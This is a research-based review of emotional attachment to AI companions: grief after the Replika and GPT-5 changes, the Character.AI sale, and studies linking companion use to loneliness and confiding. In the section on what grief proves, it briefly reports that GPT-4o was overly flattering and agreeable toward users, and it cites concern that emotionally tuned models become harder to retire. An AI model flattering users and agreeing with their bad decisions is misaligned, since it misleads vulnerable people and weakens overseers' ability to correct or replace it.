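### Grief after updates to Replika and ChatGPT

In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing those written in the 30 days before a major update to each chatbot with those written in the 30 days after.

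In February 2023, the Replika update abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers in other countries lost the feature too, and some took this as a romantic rejection. The ChatGPT update was the launch of GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and flattered users less.

Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Sadness and anger about loss also increased on both forums. Users described their chatbot as "gone" or said it had become "someone else".

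The larger rise for Replika fits its focus on intimate relationships, but its users also lost a specific feature without warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. Even so, people could have known that GPT-5 was coming without realising that GPT-4o would go. A bad redesign of a banking app would probably also increase negative posts, so the references to loss are better evidence of attachment than the overall change in mood.

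Among posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also used words connected with mental health, such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas points out that these figures describe the language of the posts and are not clinical assessments. A user might write "depressed" to describe how the update affected them, or to describe the years before they found Replika. He also expects people who post on these forums to react more strongly than the average user.

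*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of what happens when AI companions change or disappear. Users reported separation distress, depressive symptoms, isolation and grief, and often described the loss as a death. The review can't show how common these reactions are, because it included only studies about dependency or grief after a loss.

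Alcívar Ponce and colleagues use two ideas from bereavement research that help explain why an update can hurt so much. In an ambiguous loss, someone is present in one sense and absent in another. After an update, a companion may have the same name and remember the same conversations but no longer seem like the same person. Disenfranchised grief is grief that other people don't recognise. Someone mourning a chatbot may be afraid to mention it, whereas a widow gets sympathy cards and time off work.

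### Grief or withdrawal?

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* instead compares users' grief and anger over the loss of erotic roleplay on Replika to withdrawal, and suggests that chatbot use can produce patterns similar to a behavioral addiction.

Grief and withdrawal can feel alike, but a substitute should relieve withdrawal more than grief. A smoker who runs out of one brand can get relief from another, but meeting someone new does not stop a widower from missing his wife. The Replika case can't settle whether users felt grief or withdrawal, because they lost both a sexual activity and what felt to them like a partner's affection.

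The loss of GPT-4o is a better test because its users still had GPT-5, which could do most of the same things. Many of them rejected GPT-5, which is evidence against a craving for chatbots in general. But they may have craved GPT-4o's particular warmth, which GPT-5 reportedly lacked. A fairer test would offer people an equally warm model with a different character and see whether they still wanted the old one.

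### How people try to keep a companion

Some users respond to an update by trying to restore the companion they had. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) examines how they do this. Between October and December 2025, the team interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which by then had more than 75,000 members.

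People used what the researchers call "steering strategies" to create, maintain and recover their companions, such as writing instructions for how the chatbot should behave or moving the companion to another company's chatbot. To move a companion, users export their conversations, list the companion's personality traits and write prompts to reproduce it elsewhere, according to Alcívar Ponce and colleagues. Some users instead avoid all chatbots after a loss.

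Rebuilding a companion on another service is better evidence of seeking closeness than frequent use is. Opening an app takes a second, but rebuilding a companion can take much longer, and users would have little reason to do it if any friendly chatbot would satisfy them.

Whether a move succeeds depends partly on what the user thinks the companion is. Lai describes research by Jaime Banks on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users thought their companion was portable and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Those who saw it as inseparable from the app mourned its death. Lai found few accounts of users moving their companion in the #Keep4o posts, and suggests that they saw GPT-4o as inseparable from OpenAI's service. Timing may also explain why Lai's findings differ from those of Lee and colleagues. The posts Lai studied cover only nine days, during which users still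 hoped to get GPT-4o back and soon did.

Both views have a technical basis. Users can copy a companion's instructions and saved conversations to another chatbot, but not the model that turned them into replies, and a different model will follow the same instructions in a different style. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI developer said the company could not recreate GPT-4o's character by training a new model either, because a model's personality varies randomly from one training run to the next. OpenAI could still keep the old model running.

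Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people, who found company decisions, such as withdrawing a model or adding restrictions, more disruptive than the views of friends or the public. Five had human partners, and all but one of those partners knew about the AI companion. About half of the interviewees described past trauma, and eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent, often as a reason an AI companion suited them. These proportions may not apply to other users, because the sample was small and recruited entirely through companion communities or TikTok.

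### The sale of Character.AI

A companion can also be threatened by the financial failure of the company that runs it. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and any sale.

On 2 December, Character.ai announced the results of its auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Both sales still need court approval. The hearing has moved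 from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around 31 December.

Under the announced terms, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, which will pass to the new owner, Smirks and Pangs. Character.AI denies that this amounts to selling user data to a data buyer, because the new owner intends to keep the service running. Users have told these characters very personal things, and will have to trust Smirks and Pangs with them. Dent (2026) calls the firm a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The announcement does not mention a way for adults to opt out of the transfer.

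Accounts and data belonging to users under 18 will not transfer. This protects their privacy, but teenagers could permanently lose characters and conversations they cared about. It is too early to say how users have reacted to the bankruptcy. Because the models are part of the sale, adults may notice little change at first, unlike the people who opened ChatGPT in August 2025 and found GPT-4o gone.

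### What grief proves

Grief is good evidence that a bond mattered to someone. This grief, along with the effort people put into saving their companions, strengthens the case that some bonds with chatbots have at least three of the four marks of attachment: seeking closeness, a safe haven and distress at separation. The studies of loss provide little evidence on whether chatbots act as a secure base, the fourth mark. They also mostly document different marks in different people, so they don't establish that any one user shows all four.

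Grief does not show whether the relationship was good for the person, since people mourn bad marriages as well as happy ones. One #Keep4o user credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, which is a large benefit, and also called it "my everything". That phrase could be a figure of speech or a sign that the user had little else, and it is hard to tell which from the post.

Some of what people missed in GPT-4o may also have been a fault. Lee and colleagues note that it was unusually inclined to flatter and that OpenAI itself described its manner as "overly flattering or agreeable". A user's grief could be sincere even if the companion had agreed with too many of their bad decisions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's concern that tuning a model to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, making it harder to retire even for good reasons.

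De Freitas argues that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se", because it can give people security and make them more resilient. In his view, the risk is that a company's decisions can hurt people who are attached. If he is right, companies could prevent much of the harm by handling endings better. Lai suggests archives, continued access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. These measures would do less for someone whose companion had already replaced their friends, and might prolong the problem.

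The editorial on irreplaceable AI proposes using what happens after the loss to distinguish an understandable reaction from "AI attachment dysregulation", in which someone repeatedly struggles to adapt and the distress lasts or interferes with daily life. This is a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. The existing studies of posts can't test it, because Lai's ended after nine days and De Freitas's ended 30 days after each update, when many people who had lost a friend would still be grieving.

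A better study would measure the same users' moods and social lives before a change and again several months later. If they became lonelier and stayed that way, the companion had probably been helping. If they recovered and began to see more of their friends, it may have been holding them back, however much they missed it at first.

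## Companionship use, loneliness and well-being

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less connection with other people than one wants. It differs from being alone, since people can feel lonely with family around or be content by themselves. Companies often market companion apps as a remedy for loneliness, but some psychologists fear that the apps make it worse.

The disagreement involves three claims: that talking to a chatbot temporarily relieves loneliness, that lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots, and that long use makes people lonelier. All three could be true of the same man. He might install Replika because his friends have moved away, feel better after every chat, and be lonelier a year later because he never looked for new friends.

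A single survey can't separate these claims, and each needs its own kind of study.

| Claim | A study that could show it | What could mislead a simpler study |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation relieves loneliness for a while | An experiment that assigns people at random to a chatbot or another activity, then compares how lonely they feel | Loneliness often passes by itself |
| Lonely people turn to chatbots | Repeated surveys that check whether people who become lonelier later use chatbots more | Chatbot use may have come before the loneliness |
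| Long use makes people lonelier | An experiment lasting many months or, failing that, repeated surveys of the same people | A breakup or depression may increase both loneliness and chatbot use |

### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term comes from experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Earlier studies mostly relied on interviews or surveys of people who already used companion apps, so they could not separate the app's effect from people's reasons for choosing it.

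In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness before and after a single session. Some talked to an AI companion, some talked to a person, some watched YouTube videos and some did nothing. Another group talked to the AI companion believing that it was human. The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. It also helped more than participants had predicted. In a second, week-long experiment, talking to a companion continued to reduce loneliness throughout the week.

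People who rate their loneliness before and after using an AI companion may guess that the researchers hope for an improvement. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which participants rated their loneliness only afterwards, and the companion still reduced it.

The team also tested why it helped by comparing an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler chatbot that could do only basic tasks. Part of the benefit came from how competently the chatbot handled the conversation, but more came from people feeling heard, which meant feeling that the chatbot had received their words with attention, empathy and respect.

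Nicholas Epley, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago, is more sceptical. He told Fortune (2026) that a conversation with a chatbot does not give people the "sense of being known by another person", and so creates no meaningful sense of connection. The experiments don't refute him, because someone can feel heard by a chatbot for fifteen minutes and still have nobody in their life who knows them.

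### Whether the relief adds up

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether daily conversations make people less lonely. The study followed 296 students in their first semester at university, when many have left their old friends and not yet made new ones. Every day for two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. The researchers had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, as a caring friend would.

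Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for those who used the chatbot or the journal. But students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal.

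These results are compatible with the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, who measured how people felt around the time of a conversation. Li's team gave students a standard loneliness questionnaire, with questions about feeling left out or lacking companionship, before the trial and again on day 15. A chat with Sam could lift a student's mood for an evening without changing whether anyone invited them out later that week.

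Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth does not explain its failure. Students, however, expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can support someone else, and a chatbot does not need support. The trial did not test this idea separately, and a fellow student had other advantages. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a student can invite another to a study group or an event. The human pairs had also met briefly in person before they began texting, and a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end.

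The trial is therefore more useful for deciding what a university should offer than for explaining why human messages helped. A university that can pair up its new students has good reason to do that before buying them a chatbot. For someone without such a partner, the comparison with the journal matters more, and the chatbot did no better or worse than the journal on loneliness.

Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, which left less room for improvement. That can't fully explain Sam's result, because similar students improved when they texted each other. But it does mean the trial provides little evidence about severely lonely people. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist and the study's senior author, thinks companions might still help more isolated people, such as some older adults.

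*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reached a similar result with 183 people, who either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Those who saw the chatbot as more human reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends, and people with a stronger desire for social contact were more likely to see it that way. This second finding is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers could not assign people to see the chatbot as human.

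Neither trial found that a few weeks with a companion makes people lonelier. But both were too short to test the claim about long use, and ten minutes a day is far less than some users choose.

### Lower well-being among companionship users

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, studied people who had chosen to use a companion app. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, half of them for over a year. Of the respondents, 237 also donated their chats, which contained 464,687 messages.

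Participants rated six statements about their lives from 1 to 7, and their well-being score was the average. The statements covered life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from other people and a sense of belonging, so loneliness makes up only a sixth of the score.

To account for people who use chatbots for several purposes, the team identified companionship use in three ways. It asked participants to choose their main purpose, asked them to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few words, and used language models to summarise and classify the donated chats.

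| Measure of companionship use | How common it was | Difference in well-being, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | 11.8% chose companionship | 0.48 points lower (0.25 to 0.70) |
| Own description, such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% used such words | 0.32 points lower (0.17 to 0.47) |
| Donated chats | 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship chat | 0.27 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the share of such chats (0.09 to 0.46) |

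The first difference is about half a point on a seven-point scale, on which the average user scored about 4.8. That is noticeable, but much smaller than the gap between a happy person and a miserable one.

Each measure has faults. The question wording in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* shows that the companionship option also covered using chatbots to improve one's dealings with other people, so a shy user who practised small talk with a character could have chosen it. The automated analysis of chats may also have counted fiction as real need. One of its examples of "emotional and social support" is a user asking a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds like a fantasy story. All three measures gave results in the same direction, which is reassuring because their faults differ.

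The size of the gap depends on what the analysis adjusts for. The figures in the table compare people who used chatbots with equal intensity, and more intense users generally had higher well-being. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for how many close friends and relatives people had, but not for intensity, the gap for people who chose companionship as their main purpose was only 0.22 points, just large enough to be statistically significant.

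### Intensity, disclosure and friends

The intensity scale measures how much time people spend with chatbots each day, how many chatbots they can talk to about private matters, whether they are proud to tell people they use them, and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. A high score therefore partly reflects enthusiasm, which may help explain why higher scores went with higher well-being.

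Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among intense users. The gap widened because intense users with other main purposes, such as entertainment, had higher well-being than light ones, while heavy and light companionship users had about the same well-being. Among people with other main purposes, a one-unit rise in intensity went with 0.30 points more well-being. For companionship users, that estimate was 0.31 points lower, so intensity had almost no relationship with well-being.

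Willingness to tell chatbots personal things was associated with lower well-being among companionship users (about 0.30 points per unit of disclosure), but with slightly higher well-being among people who used chatbots for other purposes (0.08 points per unit). In the donated chats, 60.8% of conversations with deep disclosure were about emotional distress and 18.0% were about suicidal thoughts.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that disclosing things to a chatbot may not bring the same benefits as disclosing them to a person, because a chatbot can't confide in return. But a person who is suffering also has more painful things to disclose, so, as the researchers acknowledge, low well-being may lead to the disclosure.

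Both findings appeared only when the team measured companionship by main purpose. When they used people's own descriptions, neither intensity nor disclosure clearly changed the link between companionship and well-being. When they used donated chats, intensity made no clear difference, and the statistical model for disclosure gave no usable result. The overall link between companionship and lower well-being is better supported than the claims about which companionship users fare worst.

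Well-being was more strongly associated with having close friends and relatives than with anything the study measured about chatbots. Participants reported how many people they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. Each standard deviation increase in this number went with a well-being score about half a point higher. People with fewer such contacts disclosed more to chatbots but did not use them more intensely. They were also more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in contacts.

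The gap in well-being between companionship users and others was about the same however many close contacts people had, and further tests suggested that any variation in the gap was too small to matter. This does not fit the "social compensation" hypothesis, which holds that a companion should do the most good for people who have few friends. Under that hypothesis, the gap should shrink or reverse among people with small networks.

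The results for intensity of use are harder to interpret. Having close contacts was less strongly associated with well-being among people who used chatbots intensely. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the same result means that intense use was more strongly associated with well-being among people with few close contacts (about 0.36 points higher for each unit of intensity) than among people with many (about 0.14), which could be read as support for social compensation.

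The survey can't show which interpretation is right, because participants answered it only once. The headline of Stanford HAI's own article on the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, overstates the evidence. People whose well-being was already low may have sought out companions, and the study did not track changes in loneliness.

### Which comes first

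In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) that 2,149 people completed at least one survey, but only 979 completed all four.

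Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included advice on life decisions as well as regular social conversation and companionship. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of people had used chatbots this way. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others and with a broader measure of social connection.

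| Measure of loneliness | Did feeling lonelier predict more social chatbot use later? | Did more social chatbot use predict feeling lonelier later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant effect |

The claim that lonely people turn to chatbots held on both measures. The claim that chatbot use makes people lonelier held on only one.

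Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the two measures capture different things. Feelings of isolation can change within a few months, while social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, and she would not expect a chatbot to change it. If Dunn is right, someone who confides in ChatGPT all winter might feel more isolated by spring but still believe they have good friends.

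There are more ordinary explanations too. A single question is less reliable than a longer questionnaire, because a bad week or a different understanding of the wording can shift the answer. The broader measure may also have changed, but too little in four months for the study to detect. And finding a significant effect on one measure but not the other does not prove that the two effects differ, which researchers would have to test by comparing them directly.

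Folk and Dunn found initial evidence that social chatbot use can be followed by stronger feelings of isolation. They found no good evidence that it weakens people's broader sense of connection, but they have not ruled that out. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Even if people use chatbots more before they feel more isolated, that doesn't show that the chatbots caused the isolation either. A man who is slowly becoming depressed might talk to a chatbot more in the spring and feel more isolated by the summer, even if the chatbot had no effect on him. Folk and Dunn accounted for several major events, including breakups, moving home and becoming a parent, but an observational study can't account for everything that changes in a person's life.

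### A year before and after joining a Replika forum

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, covered a longer period by using old Reddit posts. They found 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected all their posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. The final analysis covered nearly 2,000 of them, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, published by the Finnish research institute HIIT.

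For comparison, the researchers collected posts from people who discussed ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. They matched Replika users with others who had behaved similarly on Reddit beforehand, then compared how much each group changed. For example, if signs of loneliness rose by five points among Replika users and two points among their matches, the researchers would attribute the extra three points to Replika.

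After joining, Replika users wrote more about relationships and expressed more grief, which Yuan and colleagues count among the possible benefits. But the users' posts also contained more language suggesting loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups.

The method accounts well for lasting differences between people, such as one person always being gloomier than another, but poorly for whatever made them try Replika when they did. In interviews with 18 users of AI companions, many said they had turned to one during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. A man whose wife has just died will write more about grief and loneliness over the next year with or without Replika, and his earlier posts would not have shown that she was about to die.

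The researchers looked for users from January 2023 onwards, a month before Replika removed erotic roleplay, so some of the distress in the posts may have come from losing a companion rather than having one. The date of someone's first post in a Replika forum is also only a rough guide to when they started using the app.

Software identified the signs of distress by comparing posts with the language of forums about loneliness, depression and suicide. A person who starts to feel able to talk about being lonely would therefore score as lonelier. That openness might be a good development. In interviews, Yuan and colleagues found that users valued companions as a safe place to express themselves.

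### Selection, displacement and different effects

The simplest and best-supported explanation for the link between companionship use and loneliness is selection, meaning that lonely people choose AI companions. Both of Folk and Dunn's measures support this explanation, as does the finding that Character.AI users with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship. Selection could account for much of the gap in well-being that Zhang and colleagues found. But it does not easily explain why isolation increased after people began using chatbots more, unless something else in their lives was also getting worse.

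Displacement means that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers on the Reddit study, told HIIT that companions offer constant support and so raise "the perceived cost of human relationships", which are messy and require effort. Some users describe such displacement, including a participant in the Character.AI survey who wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore."

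The harm from displacement depends on what the chatbot replaces. In Li's trial, students who texted the chatbot Sam did not see the improvement that came from texting a fellow student, but they ended up no lonelier than students who wrote in a journal. An hour with a chatbot could therefore leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have called a friend, but not if they would have watched television. Dunn similarly compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but should not replace proper meals.

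The evidence for displacement still comes mostly from what users and researchers say about it. If displacement were common and strong, social chatbot use should also have predicted lower social connection in Folk and Dunn's study, and it did not clearly do so. But they measured how connected people felt, and someone might see friends less often for several months before feeling less connected.

Chatbots may also help some people and harm others. For *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Frequency of use was not significantly related to loneliness, and session length did not predict it directly once the researchers controlled for other factors. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network and problematic use were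 better predictors. The team's model explained about half of the variation in loneliness between users.

Liu and colleagues then used a computer program to sort the users into seven profiles. They conclude that similar habits can lead to very different results, with some people gaining social confidence and others at risk of becoming more isolated. This is plausible and fits what Character.AI users wrote. One said chatbots helped with social skills in awkward situations, while another reported having stopped making friends and become very lonely.

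The profiles are weaker evidence than they appear, though. This kind of program divides people into as many groups as the researchers request, and the team chose seven partly because the groups were easy to interpret. The program also sorted people partly by traits related to loneliness, so some profiles were bound to be lonelier than others. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show that chatbots led to any of these results; a confident user, for example, may have been confident before installing the app.

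The averages in the trials could also conceal differences between people. If a chatbot made ten students less lonely and ten others lonelier by the same amount, the average would not change. Researchers could check by choosing groups in advance, such as people with no close friends, and randomly assigning enough people in each to a chatbot or another activity. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and that the question is urgent because well-intentioned companies may offer them companions that make their isolation worse.

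## Whether talking to a chatbot changes whom people confide in

Someone can start taking their troubles to ChatGPT instead of to their sister without feeling any lonelier. The change could still matter later, because people grow close partly by confiding in each other. If the sister hears less, she may confide less in return, and the two could drift apart before either feels lonely.

The main experiment on this subject is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the participants' loneliness and their dependence on the chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trial to study whom people wanted to talk to about personal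 issues, and also reports some shorter experiments.

### How the trial worked

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking to GPT-4o with three kinds of topic. GPT-4o replied in text, in a neutral and professional voice, or in an engaging and expressive voice. Some participants received a personal prompt by email each day, some received a non-personal prompt, and the rest could talk about anything.

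The researchers asked everyone to talk for at least five minutes a day and let them continue for as long as they liked. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- loneliness
- contact with people, meaning how much participants socialised with others
- emotional dependence on the chatbot
- problematic use

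The trial assigned voices and topics at random, so a clear difference between the groups would be good evidence that the voice or the topic caused it. OpenAI therefore presented the trial as a way to find "causal insights" into the effects of ChatGPT's features and of different types of use.

But every group used a chatbot. If all 981 people had become less lonely, the cause might have been ChatGPT or the daily routine of taking part in a study, or they might have improved anyway, as people who join a study at a low point often do within a month. The trial therefore can't show whether people are better or worse off for using ChatGPT at all. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* could address that question on a smaller scale, because one of its two groups played word games instead.

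The participants also differed from typical companion users. About 71% had never used a companion app, while 47% already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week. The analysis included only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded most of the others for skipping daily tasks or surveys, so the results describe people willing to use a chatbot every day for a month.

### Two versions of the results

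In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people who used voice appeared less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, although this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. Heavier daily use was correlated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and with less socialising. Fortune (2025) presented the correlation with loneliness as possibly causal, reporting that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier".

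The team later revised the paper and retitled it *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The revised version covers the same trial and the same number of people, but the team changed its analysis and conclusions. Giving people a different voice or topic changed how they and ChatGPT talked, but the revised version reports no significant effect on how people fared.

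The earlier differences were open to doubt from the start because they were small, and some depended on how long people chose to talk, which the researchers had not assigned. Three ways of talking, three kinds of topic and four outcomes also allow so many comparisons that a few will look meaningful by chance. The revision no longer supports the claim that a voice chatbot protects people from loneliness better than a text one, so it is safer not to rely on it.

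Voice or topic may still make a difference despite the revised result. With roughly 330 people for each voice or topic, the trial could have missed a small effect, and some effects may take longer than four weeks to appear.

### Why heavier use can't be read as a cause

The revised paper still reports that participants who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The trial did not randomly assign this extra use, so the finding does not show that using chatbots less would improve outcomes.

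As in the surveys of loneliness, something else could explain both longer use and greater loneliness. If a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week, she may talk to ChatGPT for longer and finish the month lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start would not account for the breakup, which came later.

The short sessions make this explanation more plausible. A few extra minutes a day seems unlikely to do much damage within a month. It seems more likely that people who were having a bad month wanted to talk for longer, but the trial can't rule out that heavier use made things worse.

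Two of the outcomes, emotional dependence and problematic use, are closely related to time spent with the chatbot, because someone who depends on it emotionally or struggles to control their use will usually spend more time with it. Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more social attraction towards it, had higher emotional dependence and problematic use. This may help identify who is at risk, but it doesn't show that the trust or attraction came first.

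A trial could test the effect of heavier chatbot use by assigning some people to talk for five minutes a day, some for an hour, and some not at all.

### Whom participants wanted to talk to

At the start and end of the month, Shi and colleagues also asked participants whom they would choose to talk to in seven situations, including "venting/talking about personal issues". Participants could choose a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, or no preference, and could select more than one. The researchers combined the two human options, then compared the answers about personal issues from the start and end of the month.

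| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before and after | Change in points | Chose a human, before and after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% to 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% to 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% to 81.6% | −1.5 |

These changes are in percentage points, although the paper writes them with a percent sign. A fall of 10.3 points from 82.6% is a relative fall of about 12%, and a rise of 11.6 points from 31.6% is a relative rise of about 37%. After a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, far more people still chose a human than chose AI.

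Comparing the groups is more informative than looking at the change within any one of them. The non-personal group used ChatGPT for the same month, so getting used to the program does not explain the shift. After adjusting for people's initial preference for AI and for voice or text, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and a little over twice as high in the open-ended group. The personal group was also significantly less likely than the non-personal group to choose a human. The open-ended group did not differ significantly on this measure, so its 5.4-point fall could be due to chance.

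The open-ended conversations are the closest to everyday use. Preference for AI rose almost as much in that group as in the personal group, even though an automated classifier labelled only 9.6% of its conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. A few supportive conversations may be enough to change someone's preference. Or people may have come to like the chatbot while talking about other parts of their lives, such as their plans, which the classifier would not have counted as emotional support.

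The groups also differed at the start of the month, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment should have made these figures similar. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred trials. The exclusions may explain it. People who disliked the idea of discussing their feelings with a chatbot may have been more likely to give up if assigned to do it every day, which would have left the personal group with more people who were open to AI. Adjusting for initial preference reduces this problem, but it can't correct for a difference in how readily people would warm to a chatbot over the month.

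The wording of the question limits the result in other ways. People could tick several boxes, so someone who ticked "human" at the start and both "human" and "chatbot" at the end had added a confidant without giving one up. Combining the two human options also hides whether people lost interest in talking to friends face to face or to people online. After discussing personal issues with ChatGPT for 28 days as part of a study, a person may tick "chatbot" partly because it is fresh in their mind.

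### When people get a listener they did not choose

The shorter experiments looked more closely at a single conversation. Shi and colleagues asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner, told them whether it was an AI or a human, and let the pair exchange messages for five minutes. The AI and human listeners had matching instructions to be supportive and empathetic. One experiment used GPT-4o in autumn 2025, and the other used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026. After exclusions, the two experiments included 944 people who shared an experience.

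Before the conversation, most people chose the AI (70% in the first experiment and 63% in the second), but only a quarter did at the start of the month-long trial. The most likely reason is that the alternative in the experiments was a stranger, whereas people in the trial could imagine a friend or a therapist.

Fear of judgment was central to whether people chose the AI or a human. Those who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgmental than a human and only slightly less supportive. Those who chose a human expected both to be equally judgmental and the human to be much more supportive.

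The AI's advantage after the conversation depended on whether people had wanted to talk to an AI or a human. Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one rated the conversation more than a point higher on a seven-point scale for satisfaction, enjoyment and wanting to continue than those who got a human. They also felt more empathy from their partner. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got an AI did not give significantly higher ratings for empathy, enjoyment or wanting to continue, but they did rate their satisfaction about half a point higher. The "only" in the paper's title is therefore a little too strong.

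This qualifies the many studies in which people rate AI's supportive messages above human ones, because the advantage may come largely from people who already like the idea of talking to an AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the user had wanted an AI, which suggests that people experienced similar replies differently.

The title could also mislead readers into thinking that choosing a partner made the support better. The researchers randomised the partner but not the preference, and people who prefer AI probably differ from others in many ways. To test the effect of choice, they would have to give some people a choice and others none. The human listeners were also a modest standard of comparison, since they were other study participants who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57. A close friend who knows the person's history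 might do much better.

### Which conversations went with the shift

Shi and colleagues reanalyzed the month-long trial to see which kinds of conversation predicted people's final preferences. They used language models to measure 13 behaviors, seven by the user and six by ChatGPT. Twelve predicted both a higher chance of choosing AI for personal issues and a lower chance of choosing a human, after adjusting for people's initial preference, the topic, and whether they used voice or text.

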